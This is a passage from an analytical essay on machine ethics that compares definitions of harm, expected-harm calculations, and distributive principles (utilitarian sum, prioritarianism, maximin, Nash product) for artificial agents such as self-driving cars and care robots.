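The two groups disagree about how to choose the comparison. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient who then has a rare and terrible reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default action, so by Richens and colleagues' measure the drug did no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a baseline and doesn't imply that the action is right. They say that in this case one should compare the drug with no treatment, and by that comparison the drug harmed the patient.

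The definition of harm from Beckers and colleagues faces a counterexample. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer attempts a rescue and another will fire if he doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. The definition implies that the officer harmed him, because the first sharpshooter did not fire and, with that fact held fixed, a rescue would have succeeded. This looks like the wrong answer, although holding facts fixed in the same way gave the right one for Batman.

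A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), works through the two treatments again, comparing each with every alternative and taking being cured as the default. On this account, treatment 2 harms all of the 20% of patients it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% die after it and four-fifths of those would have survived on treatment 2. Richens and colleagues reply that medicine normally measures a drug's harms against a placebo, and calls a drug that falls short of the best alternative less effective, not harmful. Their usage seems closer to how doctors talk.

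Neither group offers a general rule for choosing the default, and both regard the freedom to choose as an advantage. It probably is for a person analysing a case afterwards, but an artificial agent needs the default before it acts, so its designers have to decide in advance what each person is entitled to expect. The definition of Beckers and colleagues also takes a lot of computation to apply. They expect most practical models to be small enough for this not to matter, but Richens and colleagues point out that even their simple drug model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, so the definition cannot be applied by checking each case.

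### The robot that stands still

Beckers and colleagues also object that if "no treatment" is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. If only harm counted, it would be better to withhold treatment 2, even though 50 patients in 100 would then die instead of 20. Richens and colleagues avoid this by also giving weight to benefits. On their formula, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so withholding the treatment scores higher only if λ is above 3.

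A robot that considered only the harm it caused would face the hospital's problem with every movement. For example, a frail man who wants to get out of bed might have a 1 in 10 chance of falling if he gets up alone and 1 in 1,000 if his home robot helps. If harm is measured against what would happen if the robot stood still, standing still is harmless by definition. Helping does harm in the rare case where he falls with help and would not have fallen without it. That chance is tiny but above zero, so the robot stands still. This respects his negative right not to be harmed but ignores any positive right to be helped.

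The robot moves if the baseline is instead what a competent carer would do, because standing still then has an expected harm of nearly 0.1 falls. Asimov's ban on allowing harm through inaction has a similar effect, but it also leads to the robots Moor describes, which roam the world looking for harm to prevent.

Some designers might program machines to freeze whenever a situation calls for moral judgement. Fabio Fossa considers this option in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), in which eight researchers answer critics who think safe robots are enough. He notes that such machines would no longer be autonomous and would lose much of their appeal. Ben Byford worries that a machine with only safety features will fail to act in situations its code does not cover. Freezing can also be dangerous, as it would be for a car in a fast lane.

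Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who also contribute to the reply, argue that the best action may involve harming someone. A robot looking after a young child might rightly push him over to stop him running in front of a speeding car. On the simple comparative account, the push does not harm him overall, since the car would have done far worse. If we treat the push like Bob's swerve, it harms him without strictly harming him. Either way, a robot with an absolute ban on injuring people would have to let him run in front of the car.

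The example refutes the rule "never harm" but not the rule "minimise harm", because a bruise is less harm than a collision. Fossa gives a case that also challenges the second rule. A patient whose illness has weakened her body but not her judgement decides to stop eating, and her robot carer continues to feed her. It does so safely and may well be keeping her from a worse outcome, but it does not respect her decision. Erica Neely, another contributor, concludes that preventing harm is a reasonable goal for an ethical agent but cannot be its only one.

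Adam Poulsen's answer is to rank the goals. He describes a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering and speed, but locks the controls if the user is about to hit something. This gives the user a good deal of freedom at little risk. It would not help Fossa's patient, whose freedom and physical safety conflict.

### Adding up expected harm

An agent usually has to act before it knows which outcome will follow, so it multiplies the severity of each possible harm by its probability. The sum of these products over all possible outcomes is the expected harm. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a harm of severity 0.5 adds 0.0005 to the sum. The AI Act proposal names the same two factors, and planning software for driverless cars can multiply them in the same way.

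*Quantifying Harm* measures the severity of a harm by taking the lower of the default utility and the utility of the better alternative, then subtracting the actual utility. Suppose the customary tip on a $100 restaurant bill is $20 and each dollar is worth 0.01 to the waiter. A customer who has only $5 in cash and leaves $1 does a harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. A customer who has $30 and leaves $20 does no harm, although leaving all $30 would maximise the waiter's utility.

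The default matters even more under uncertainty. Suppose a drug keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery restores full health (1) but has a 2% chance of killing him (0). If the default is full health, the expected harm is 0.5 for the drug and 0.02 for surgery. If he has been on the drug for years and the default is 0.5, the expected harm is 0 for the drug and 0.01 for surgery, so minimising harm now favours the drug. Beckers and colleagues think this captures the idea that one should not gamble when a good enough result is certain. That is persuasive if surgery kills 30% of patients, but less so at 2%, when following the rule means giving up a 98% chance of a complete cure.

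Beckers and colleagues also consider weighting probabilities the way people do. In their example, driving at 80% of the speed limit cuts the chance of a fatal accident from one in a million to one in two million, but most people still want a car that drives at the limit. Treating such small chances as zero would reproduce this preference. But people also exaggerate small risks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result. A machine that used the same weights would repeat such mistakes, and Beckers and colleagues accept that policymakers must consider what people should do as well as what they do.

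The obvious next step is to add up everyone's expected harm. Adding up *utilities* has the notorious result that a hospital should kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. Beckers and colleagues argue that a suitable default is enough to avoid this result. If the default is for everyone to continue in their current state of health, they say, taking the organs harms Billy and refusing to take them harms nobody. This seems to require that the default for the patients is death. If it is being alive, even in poor health, then refusing leaves each of them below the default when an operation would have saved them. Under the definition, refusing would then harm five people and taking the organs would harm one.

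Even with agreed defaults, adding up harm doesn't show who bears it. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One policy harms people at random, and the other harms only members of an identifiable group, such as poor African Americans. The totals are equal, but most people would feel very differently about the two policies. A policy certain to harm one particular person also has the same total as one that gives each of *n* people a 1 in *n* chance of that harm.

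Their remedy is to list in advance the groups that a policy must not burden disproportionately, and to add a penalty, α, if the average harm in any of these groups exceeds the population's average by more than a margin, β. Suppose the group has 2,000 members, α is 500 and β is 0.1.

| | Harm at random | Harm only in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of harm | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average in the population | 0.01 | 0.01 |
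| Average in the group | about 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Sum with penalty | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The penalty gives the expected verdict here, but it is crude. A policy that harmed 600 members of the group and nobody else would score 1,100, so an agent would prefer to harm 1,000 people at random. The penalty also applies in full at a single threshold. Harming 204 members of the group scores 204, and harming one more scores 705. Beyond that point, concentrating the harm further adds no further penalty. If every available policy burdens some listed group, the penalty cancels out and the agent compares only the sums of harm.

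Another problem for it comes from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who says that most people think one premature death is worse than any number of moderate headaches. If a death counts as 1 and a headache as one-millionth, five million headaches add up to 5 and outweigh the death. Beckers and colleagues suggest treating the person who dies as a group of one. With the same penalty, the death then scores 501, which outweighs five million headaches but not 502 million. A larger penalty raises the number of headaches needed to outweigh the death, but no finite penalty makes the death worse than *any* number of them.

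## Whether minimising total harm is enough

There is a respectable argument that a self-interested person who had to choose impartially would choose the rule of minimising total harm, even though many people think the rule's main defect is that it does not consider who bears the harm.

### The equal-chance argument

The economist John Harsanyi published the argument in 1953. He imagined someone choosing between ways of running a society without knowing which of its members she will turn out to be. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, set out his reasoning, which takes three steps for a society of N people:

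1. The chooser assumes that she has the same chance, 1/N, of being each person.
2. She wants the best prospects for herself, so she maximises her expected utility. This is the sum of 1/N × Uᵢ over all N people, where Uᵢ is the utility of person *i*.
3. Taking out the common factor gives (U₁ + U₂ + … + U_N)/N, which is the society's average utility. She therefore chooses the society with the highest average.

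Suppose one way of organising a village's ambulances gives its five inhabitants well-being of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and another gives all of them 7. A chooser who is equally likely to be any of the five has an expected utility of 37/5 = 7.4 under the first scheme and 35/5 = 7 under the second. She picks the first, although she has a one in five chance of ending up at 1. If every option has the same number of people, the option with the highest average well-being also has the highest total. If harm is a loss of well-being from a fixed starting point, that option also has the least total harm.

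*Interpersonal Comparison of Welfare Based on Harsanyi's Equiprobability Model* (Gandjour, 2021) lists two assumptions behind Harsanyi's conclusion: the chooser follows the Bayesian rules of rational choice, and one can compare the utility of different people. The philosopher John Rawls objected that there seem to be no objective grounds for Harsanyi's assumption that the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone, in a passage quoted in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and the original position*.

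This objection is less damaging if the equal chance is just a precise way to state impartiality, meaning that nobody's interests get extra weight. The second step seems more open to doubt. A chooser who dreads being the fifth villager might prefer the scheme that gives everyone 7. Harsanyi's defenders can answer that the utility numbers already include her attitude to risk. The usual method derives a person's utilities from the gambles she would accept, so if a life at 1 frightens her that much, its score should have been lower. This is a good reply about utility in that technical sense, but the argument also needs a scale built from gambles to measure how well a person's life goes, and the reply doesn't show that it does.

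### One setting for every car

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller came to a similar conclusion about self-driving cars in 2017, starting from the self-interest of car owners. If owners choose how their cars behave when a crash is unavoidable, they can pick a selfish setting, which protects the people in the car whatever the harm to others, or a moral setting, which minimises harm to everyone. In *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their paper, Pan (2022) gives an example with three people in two cars. On average, 1.5 people die if the cars use the selfish setting, and 1 dies if they use the moral setting.

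These figures follow if one car carries two people and the other carries one, only one car can escape, and chance decides which car gets to choose. Harm-minimising cars always sacrifice the lone traveller. Selfish cars sacrifice the people in the other car, which means one death half of the time and two deaths the other half. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the three has these chances of dying:

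| | Everyone else minimises harm | Everyone else is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Own setting minimises harm | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Own setting is selfish | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The selfish setting is safer in both columns for the person who chooses it. But if everyone chooses it, everyone's chance of dying is 1/2 instead of 1/3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Gogoll and Müller expect even well-meaning owners to switch to the selfish setting eventually, because they do not want others to take advantage of them. They propose that the government impose one setting on every car. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, quotes that setting's maxim as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

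The argument rules out letting owners be more selfish than the common rule, but not letting them be less selfish. *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018) suggests such a compromise, with general limits for everyone and some freedom to be more altruistic within them.

The assumption of ignorance is a more serious difficulty. As Hübner and White point out, Harsanyi imposes ignorance as a moral constraint, whereas Gogoll and Müller treat it as a fact that drivers cannot know what position they will occupy in a future accident. But drivers know quite a lot about their likely position. A salesman who always travels alone would die in every one of these two-car crashes under the mandatory rule, and in only half of them if all cars were selfish, so the rule is not in his interest. He might accept it if he agreed to reason as though he could be anybody, but then the argument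 would rest on impartiality, as Harsanyi's does, rather than on self-interest.

A more modest claim is easier to defend. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2015) argues that whether a safety feature is in someone's interest depends on the risks at the time of the decision. If flying to South Africa is safer than going by boat, advising a traveller to fly is good advice even if the plane crashes. Similarly, if self-driving cars make everyone safer, introducing them sacrifices nobody, although some people will die in them. The salesman may well be in this position. This is a reason to introduce the cars, but it doesn't settle how they should behave in a crash.

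The mandatory rule could also fail to minimise total harm. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* presents survey evidence that requiring cars to save the most lives would put off so many buyers that fewer lives would be saved. If that is right, someone who cares only about total harm should oppose the rule and let owners choose their cars' ethical settings.

### Why a machine might suit utilitarianism

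Caspar Oesterheld argues, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, that the case for utilitarianism is stronger when the agent is a machine. He thinks that non-consequentialist theories depend on distinctions nobody can state precisely, such as the one between an action's direct and indirect consequences. Nobody thinks that lifting an arm and bending a finger is intrinsically wrong, but it is wrong when the hand holds a gun and a person is in front of it, because of what will happen to that person. People cope with vague distinctions because they ignore remote consequences in similar ways, but a machine may not represent causes as people do.

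His other main argument is that the victims of an action don't care about the agent's intentions or moral purity. As with a thunderstorm, people only want a powerful machine not to hurt them. So even an engineer who follows strict duties in her own life might reasonably build a machine that chooses actions only by their outcomes.

Oesterheld recommends *preference utilitarianism*, which holds that the right action is the one that best fulfils everyone's preferences, with stronger preferences counting for more. Critics of utilitarian machines usually object that they would do something nobody wants, such as forcing people to live in a tedious paradise. Oesterheld replies that a machine that fulfils preferences won't do something nobody wants.

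These are good reasons to judge a machine by outcomes, but not by total harm alone, because the distribution of harm is as much a part of the outcome as the total. A formula that gives extra weight to large losses uses the same well-being numbers as the total and can be just as precise. The victims may not care about the machine's motives, but presumably they care a great deal about why they were the ones harmed.

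### The argument for built-in fairness

The argument for giving an agent a principle of distribution works only if the total leaves something out. With that premise in second place, it runs:

1. The choices of an artificial moral agent allocate harm and benefit among people.
2. Options with equal totals can differ morally.
3. Designers cannot settle each allocation in advance.
4. The agent therefore needs a principle of distribution.

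One might deny the first premise because programmers do not choose victims. Liu (2018), in *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles*, points out that a car's program only makes some outcomes more likely than others, which is very different from targeting a particular person. That is true, but shifting probabilities from one person to another is still a way of allocating harm. Bracanović would go further and leave cars without any rule for choosing one human life over another. But if a car's only rule is to brake and stay in its lane, the harm still goes to whoever is in the lane. Hübner and White observe that if nobody settles such matters openly, the overall set-up of a car's driving controls settles them implicitly, so the first premise seems to hold.

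The third premise is also fairly safe, for the reasons in the section on foreseeing an agent's choices. The one kind of exception is a class of cases that designers can settle with a simple instruction. For a car, "brake and stay in the lane" may be a perfectly good instruction, because cars rarely have to choose whom to hit. But many agents have no equivalent of braking. For example, an agent that distributes medicine or appointments has to give them to somebody.

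That leaves the second premise, where most of the disagreement lies.

### One large loss or ten small ones

Suppose an agent can either let one person lose 10 units of well-being or let ten people lose 1 unit each. Harsanyi's chooser is indifferent, since a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 units is as bad to her as a certain loss of 1, but most people would rather spread the loss.

A utilitarian can explain much of this preference while still judging outcomes by total well-being. Money and goods have diminishing returns, so each extra pound does less for a person who already has many. Harsanyi (1985) bases the value of economic equality on this fact and holds that only the equal consideration of people's interests matters in itself. If well-being rises with the square root of income, losing £900 lowers the well-being of somebody with £2,500 from 50 units to 40, but lowers that of somebody with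 £40,000 by only about 2.3 units. A machine that minimises total harm will therefore take the money from the richer person, even without a principle of fairness.

The premise is about units of well-being, which already account for diminishing returns. Losing ten units is by definition ten times as bad for a person as losing one, so the objection doesn't refute the premise. People who imagine losing ten units as something like losing ten banknotes are probably misjudging the case. Anyone who understands this and still prefers to spread the loss cares about something that the total doesn't include.

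Diminishing returns can also wrongly favour people who are better off. For example, a course of treatment might give a healthy person ten more good years, but only six to someone who has had a hard life with a chronic illness, because the illness limits the benefit. Considering only the total would favour the healthy person, even though the sick person is worse off.

Bracanović quotes Rawls's objection that utilitarian schemes disregard "the distinction between persons". A woman may reasonably accept a painful operation to gain many good years, because she gets the years as well as the pain. But the person who loses ten units gets nothing in return for what the other ten people keep. A utilitarian may answer that this person would have accepted the gamble without knowing who they would be. Perhaps, but they didn't accept it, and telling them that they would have does little to make up for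 the loss.

This does not prove that distribution matters, because a consistent utilitarian can say that the two options are equally good and that the preference for spreading losses comes from bad habits in reasoning about numbers. The premise is also weaker than it may seem. If distribution matters only when totals are equal, it is just a tie-breaker, and exact ties are rare. Fairness will change few decisions unless it is sometimes worth accepting a larger total of harm to achieve it.

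### The rider with the helmet

In a well-known test case, a self-driving car cannot avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Nyholm credits the example to the transportation researcher Noah Goodall. According to Zócalo Public Square, helmets reduce fatalities by 22% to 42%. If the rider without a helmet has a 50% chance of dying in this collision, the rider with one has a 29% to 39% chance. A car that minimises expected harm will hit the rider with the helmet, because her helmet makes her less likely to die.

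Patrick Lin (2015), in *Autonomes Fahren*, objects that the car in effect penalises motorcyclists for the responsible decision to wear a helmet. He adds that some might stop wearing them to avoid becoming targets, and that buyers might avoid makes of car known for safety, such as Volvo, for the same reason.

A utilitarian can share the worry about incentives. If hitting helmeted riders makes other riders stop wearing helmets, more people will die in ordinary crashes, and a designer who adds up all the harm will count those deaths. On this view, the original calculation left out these later deaths, and a better one rules out hitting the helmeted rider.

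But that depends on how riders would respond. Suppose that one motorcycle crash in 100,000 involved a car choosing between two riders. A sensible rider would keep her helmet on for protection in the other 99,999, so the incentive to ride without one would be too weak to matter. It would also be weak where the police enforce helmet laws, or where riders do not know how cars choose. In all these situations, hitting the rider with the helmet still minimises total harm, even when the effect on incentives is counted. If that still seems unfair, the objection must rest on something other than incentives.

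It is harder to say exactly why this is unfair. Giving priority to whoever would end up worst off would again mean hitting the rider with the helmet, because the unprotected rider would be worse off if hit. The complaint seems to concern the riders' claims, meaning what each can reasonably demand given what they have done. Some people would go further and say the rider without a helmet ought to be hit because he was reckless. Lin remarks that even if this is correct, it takes us beyond harm into questions of justice. One could also refuse to judge either rider and toss a coin. All three positions reject minimising total harm, but only the coin toss is purely about sharing a risk.

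### The same choice a thousand times

A human driver who swerved towards the rider with the helmet would be making one split-second decision, but Liu points out that cars running the same program would make that choice every time. Manufacturers copy one program into a whole fleet, and even separate learning systems can come to behave the same way if they have similar goals and face similar conditions. A choice that is defensible in a single case may then place a permanently greater burden on one group.

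In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such encounters, a rider who is hit has a 35% chance of dying with a helmet and a 50% chance without one. Human drivers react in different ways, so they might hit riders with and without helmets about equally often.

| Who dies in 1,000 encounters | Human drivers | Identical harm-minimising cars |
|---|---|---|
| Riders with helmets | 175 | 350 |
| Riders without helmets | 250 | 0 |
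| **Total** | **425** | **350** |

The cars save 75 lives, but twice as many helmeted riders die. Liu gives a similar example about age and sex. A person who had to choose between a girl and an elderly woman could give acceptable reasons for sparing the girl, but a system that always did so would discriminate against elderly women. Lawyers would struggle to challenge this, because each decision has a justification and nobody intends the pattern.

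John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, raises two possible replies to an earlier version of Liu's argument. First, manufacturers might program their cars with different moral theories, so that BMWs followed one and Audis another. He thinks this would probably produce less variety than human drivers do, though he admits nobody knows how much variety there is now. Second, the cars might switch at random between moral rules.

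In the helmet case, an even lottery would produce the same figures as human drivers, including the 75 extra deaths. It is a remedy only for someone who believes that sharing the risk is worth that many lives. I doubt many people do, though they may find a smaller increase in total harm easier to accept. But a designer who makes even that trade is already using a principle of distribution.

Liu also asks what would happen if cars maximised overall well-being instead of only minimising the harm of the collision. This would favour sparing people on whom many others depend. He imagines an "immunity device" that makes cars steer away from whoever carries it. If everyone had one, the devices would be useless unless they were ranked, and a car would then aim for the lowest-ranked person within reach. Danaher notes that this differs from buying better health insurance because turning the car away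 from one person turns it towards another. A utilitarian will say that the resentment and fear would outweigh the benefits. That may be true, but it is odd if people being upset is the only thing wrong with the scheme.

### The survival lottery

The philosopher John Harris proposed a harsher test in 1975. In his survival lottery, everyone has a number. Whenever two or more patients are dying because no donor organs are available, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person and give the organs to the patients. Suppose that in a population of a million, 500 people a year die for lack of an organ, and that one body can save five of them. The lottery would kill 100 people a year and save 500. Each person's yearly risk of dying, whether for lack of an organ or in the lottery, would fall from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000.

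Anyone who only wants to stay alive and doesn't know whether she will be healthy or ill should therefore vote for the lottery. Hübner and White point out that Gogoll and Müller's argument has the same structure. Harsanyi was concerned with distributing resources, whereas a crash rule and the lottery both distribute deaths and injuries.

Most utilitarians reject schemes of this sort because of their side effects. Bracanović lists several versions of this reply, in which people would stop trusting doctors and avoid hospitals, doctors would misjudge whom to sacrifice, and everybody would live in fear. These effects are real, but they depend on people's reactions, which can change. Drivers have grown used to a risk of death on the roads, and the lottery would make its participants safer than before. If people got used to the lottery too, the objection would disappear.

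Oesterheld's answer has a similar weakness. He says that a machine that fulfils preferences will not take people's organs if no one wants it to. But the 500 patients want it to very much, and perhaps their families do too. The machine has to weigh their preferences against everyone else's, and if most people came to accept the lottery because it made them safer, the person selected would have no further grounds for complaint.

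The survival lottery is a powerful objection to minimising total harm, but it gives little support to the second premise. People object to the lottery because it involves killing, not because it shares the burden unfairly. Everyone runs the same risk of being drawn, and Harris even considers refinements to keep the age distribution just.

### Rights, claims and bystanders

The most serious objection to the argument for built-in fairness is that a machine perhaps needs only limits on what it may do to people, and can minimise harm within those limits.

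Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley problem in 1967, compared two hospital cases. In one, a single patient needs a huge dose of a drug that could save five others. In the other, a surgeon could kill a patient and use his organs to save five. It is acceptable to give the drug to the five even though the one will die, but not to kill the patient for his organs. Foot argues that this is because a person's negative right against harm is stronger than anyone's positive right to help. In the drug case, the doctor is choosing only whom to help, so he can choose to save the greater number. The surgeon would violate a negative right to provide aid.

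Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, applies the distinction to a car. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, he will hit and kill the pedestrians. If it accelerates into him, he will die and they will be safe. Keeling thinks the car may brake, whereas minimising harm would require it to kill the motorcyclist. He compares such a case, which may never happen, to the ideal gas of physics, which doesn't exist but helps to show how real gases behave.

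Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that Foot had found the relevant difference. In her version of the trolley problem, a bystander is permitted to turn the trolley towards one person, although this means killing one instead of letting five die. She looked instead at the claims of particular people. In one example, five railway workmen on the main track know the danger and earn extra pay for it. On the side track, a man is having a picnic at the invitation of the mayor, who assured him the place was safe. Thomson holds that if the mayor is at the switch, he should let the five die.

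Hübner and White take a distinction between people *involved* and *uninvolved* in a crash from these two discussions. A car should not drive into a café to save a larger number of people on the road. Among the people who are involved, it should still minimise harm. They give two readings of the distinction, without choosing between them. On the rights reading, the uninvolved are those who would be unaffected if the car took no action. On the claims reading, they are those who can legitimately expect to be safe where they are, do not benefit from self-driving cars, and have not accepted the dangers of traffic. The readings disagree about some people:

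| | Rights reading | Claims reading |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger in the car about to crash | Involved | Involved |
| Driver in the next lane, whom the car would miss | Uninvolved | Involved |
| Café customer in the path of a car already out of control | Involved | Uninvolved |
| Pedestrian on a pavement, whom the car would miss | Uninvolved | Uninvolved |

The rights reading also needs a definition of inaction for a car. A moving car is always steering or braking, so designers again have to choose a baseline, as they do when they define harm. Foot herself thought that a trolley's driver would kill someone whichever way he steered, and so should kill as few people as possible. Hübner and White reply that the designer of a crash algorithm is more like Thomson's bystander. The claims reading avoids this problem, but it requires the car to have a lot of information about the people around it.

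Gogoll and Müller might try to add the same protection to their own rule, since they leave open who should count among "all people affected". Hübner and White argue that Gogoll and Müller's method gives them no principled way to exclude bystanders, because everyone is as likely to be a bystander as anything else. This may slightly overstate the problem, since a self-interested person might value having some places where no car will ever aim at her. But she would value them only for the safety and peace of mind they gave her, and saving enough lives elsewhere would outweigh that.

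Bracanović raises a stricter objection. He argues from Kant that sacrificing some people to save a greater number uses them merely as means, whether the decision comes from a machine or from a human committee with the power to freeze time and deliberate. His argument fits the organ lottery better than the crash, because the patients need the donor's body, whereas a car that swerves towards a pedestrian to save others would still save them if she weren't there, and the outcome would be better.

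Constraints have practical advantages too. Hübner and White note that a car which never leaves its lane or enters certain zones is easier for other drivers to predict than one that constantly recalculates the best outcome. Constraints also depend less on uncertain forecasts.

### Where constraints run out

None of these protections is a principle of distribution. A right against being killed doesn't depend on how well off its holder is, or on how large a share of the harm others bear. Under Hübner and White's distinction, a designer leaves some people out of the calculation but still minimises total harm among the rest. So the lottery and café cases show that minimising harm needs limits, but they don't show that distributive fairness is needed.

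The helmet case lies in between. Both riders have chosen to be on the road, so on the claims reading as it stands both are involved, and the car should minimise harm by hitting the one with the helmet. Thomson's approach allows a different answer, because carelessness can weaken a person's claim. In another article, Bracanović objects to rules that merely count lives, arguing that justice requires treating equals equally and unequals unequally. He also rejects trying to fix these rules by taking people's characteristics into account, and concludes that engineers would do better to prevent the crashes.

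A designer could include these considerations in the total. Keeling observes that an agent's utility function can score an outcome in which the agent kills someone as worse than one in which it lets someone die, and that the function could also account for responsibility or fairness. This is a sensible way to write the program, but a designer who does it has accepted that the plain sum of harm is not enough, and still has to decide how much the fairness of an outcome should count.

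The need for a distributive principle is clearest when nobody's rights are at stake and no one has a special claim. In a variant of Foot's drug case, a dose can spare either one patient ten units of suffering or eleven patients one unit each. The agent harms nobody and breaks no promise either way. Incentives barely matter, and the units already account for diminishing returns. Minimising the total means treating the eleven. Someone who thinks the one patient should come first, as many people would, has to explain why a large loss to one person can outweigh a slightly larger sum of small losses, and by how much. An agent that schedules a clinic's appointments makes choices of this kind all day, and a rule against harming bystanders does not help it make them.

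## Principles for a fair distribution

An agent may have to choose between one patient suffering ten units and eleven patients suffering one unit each. To make that choice, it needs a formula that ranks the options based on everyone's well-being. Economists call the formula a *social welfare function* if it does this by giving each option a single number. Philosophers and economists have proposed several principles for a fair distribution, which can lead to different choices in the same case.

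Suppose an agent is choosing among three possible rosters of home-care visits for three people. Roster X would give them well-being of 90, 90 and 10, roster Y 70, 60 and 40, and roster Z 50 each. As before, one unit is the same benefit whoever gets it. In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) insists on this assumption because without it we cannot ask whether a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Like Parfit, we assume for now that nobody deserves more than anyone else.

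If *w* is a person's well-being, the main principles are:

- The *utilitarian sum* adds up everyone's well-being: w₁ + w₂ + w₃.
- *Equality* compares people with each other. A simple measure adds the gaps between every pair, |w₁ − w₂| + |w₁ − w₃| + |w₂ − w₃|, and the smallest result is best.
- *Priority to the worse off*, or prioritarianism, adds up numbers that rise more and more slowly as well-being rises. With square roots, the formula is √w₁ + √w₂ + √w₃.
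- *Sufficiency* counts the people who have enough, meaning those with w ≥ t for some threshold *t*.
- *Maximin* scores an option by its worst-off person, min(w₁, w₂, w₃). *Leximin* does the same but breaks ties by the next worst off, and so on upwards.
- The *Nash product* comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining and multiplies everyone's well-being: w₁ × w₂ × w₃.
- A *rank-weighted sum*, or generalised Gini function, lines people up from worst off to best off and gives the worse off larger weights. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, it is 3 × lowest + 2 × middle + 1 × highest.

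| | X: 90, 90, 10 | Y: 70, 60, 40 | Z: 50, 50, 50 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 190 | 170 | 150 | X |
| Square roots | 9.49 + 9.49 + 3.16 = 22.14 | 8.37 + 7.75 + 6.32 = 22.44 | 3 × 7.07 = 21.21 | Y |
| Nash product | 81,000 | 168,000 | 125,000 | Y |
| Rank weights | 30 + 180 + 90 = 300 | 120 + 120 + 70 = 310 | 150 + 100 + 50 = 300 | Y |
| Maximin | 10 | 40 | 50 | Z |
| Sum of gaps | 0 + 80 + 80 = 160 | 10 + 30 + 20 = 60 | 0 | Z |
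| People with at least 40 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Y or Z |
| People with at least 50 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Z |

### Equality and levelling down

Parfit distinguishes two reasons for caring about equality. *Telic* egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. A formula that scores outcomes by the gaps between people reflects this view. *Deontic* egalitarians think inequality is unjust when somebody wrongly produces or maintains it, so they don't object to inequalities that nobody could have prevented.

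This exposes it to what Parfit calls the *levelling down objection*. If a disaster left all three people in roster X at 10, the sum of gaps would fall from 160 to 0, the best possible score, even though two people lost 80 units each and nobody gained. In Parfit's own example, the telic view implies that blinding the sighted would be in one way an improvement, even if their eyes were not given to the blind.

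Hardly anyone cares only about equality. Parfit's *pluralist* egalitarian also wants people to be better off, and a designer could capture both aims by subtracting a fraction of the gaps from the sum. With a fraction of one quarter, X scores 190 − 40 = 150, Y scores 170 − 15 = 155, and Z scores 150. These are exactly half the rank-weighted scores, and with this fraction the same is true for any three people. So the weights 3, 2 and 1 are one precise version of pluralist egalitarianism. Levelling down always lowers the score under these weights, because a gain to anyone raises it. If the fraction were above one half, a gain to the best-off person would lower the score.

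Parfit (2012) thinks we should reject theories that make implausible claims about which facts can make an outcome better, even if they reject levelling down all things considered. When the disaster strikes roster X, the pluralist score falls from 150 to 30, but the penalty for inequality shrinks from 40 to 0, which counts as an improvement in one respect. Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection without seriously revising their view. They can deny that an outcome must be better *for someone* to be better in any way. For example, many people think it is bad if a murderer has a happier life than his victims' families, even if making him miserable would help nobody.

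For a designer who only needs the agent to choose well, the pluralist formula seems safe. The dispute is about why it works.

### How much priority

Prioritarians avoid the objection because they don't care about gaps between people. Parfit compares the badly off to people high up a mountain, who find it harder to breathe, but not because other people are lower down. In the same way, a benefit to a badly off person matters more because of how badly off she is, and it would matter just as much if nobody were better off.

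Parfit leaves it to our judgement how much more a benefit matters when it goes to someone worse off, but a machine needs a number. If we add up the square roots of people's well-being, an extra unit for someone at 10 counts about three times as much as an extra unit for someone at 90. The Nash product gives the same ranking as adding up logarithms, which makes the extra unit count about nine times as much. In both cases, the value of an extra unit is proportional to 1/w^γ, where w is the person's well-being and γ (gamma) is the strength of the priority. The plain sum has γ = 0, square roots have γ = 0.5 and the Nash product has γ = 1. As γ grows, the ranking approaches leximin.

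The choice of γ matters less for the rosters than one might expect, because Y comes first from γ = 0.5 to γ = 4. X comes first at 0.4, and Z comes first at 5.

The choice between square roots and the Nash product matters more in the clinic. Suppose that each of the twelve patients will be at 50 if treated. Treating the eleven leaves one patient at 40, and treating the one leaves eleven at 49. With square roots, the loss to the one patient is 0.747 and the combined loss to the eleven is 0.782, so the agent should still treat the eleven. Under the Nash product, the agent should instead treat the one, but only by a narrow margin, because the one patient's loss multiplies the product by 0.8 and the eleven losses together multiply it by 0.98¹¹, or about 0.801. Someone who firmly believes that the one patient should come first needs a rule that gives more priority to the worse off than either of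 these does.

Benjamin Lange (2016), in *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?*, doubts that only absolute levels matter. In his example, a couple will have either Anne and Betty or Chloe and Daisy, with equal probability. On a scale where 1 is full health, moving to the coast would raise Anne from 0.5 to 0.7, and moving to the countryside would do the same for Chloe. Betty would be at 0.2 and Daisy at 1 wherever the family lived.

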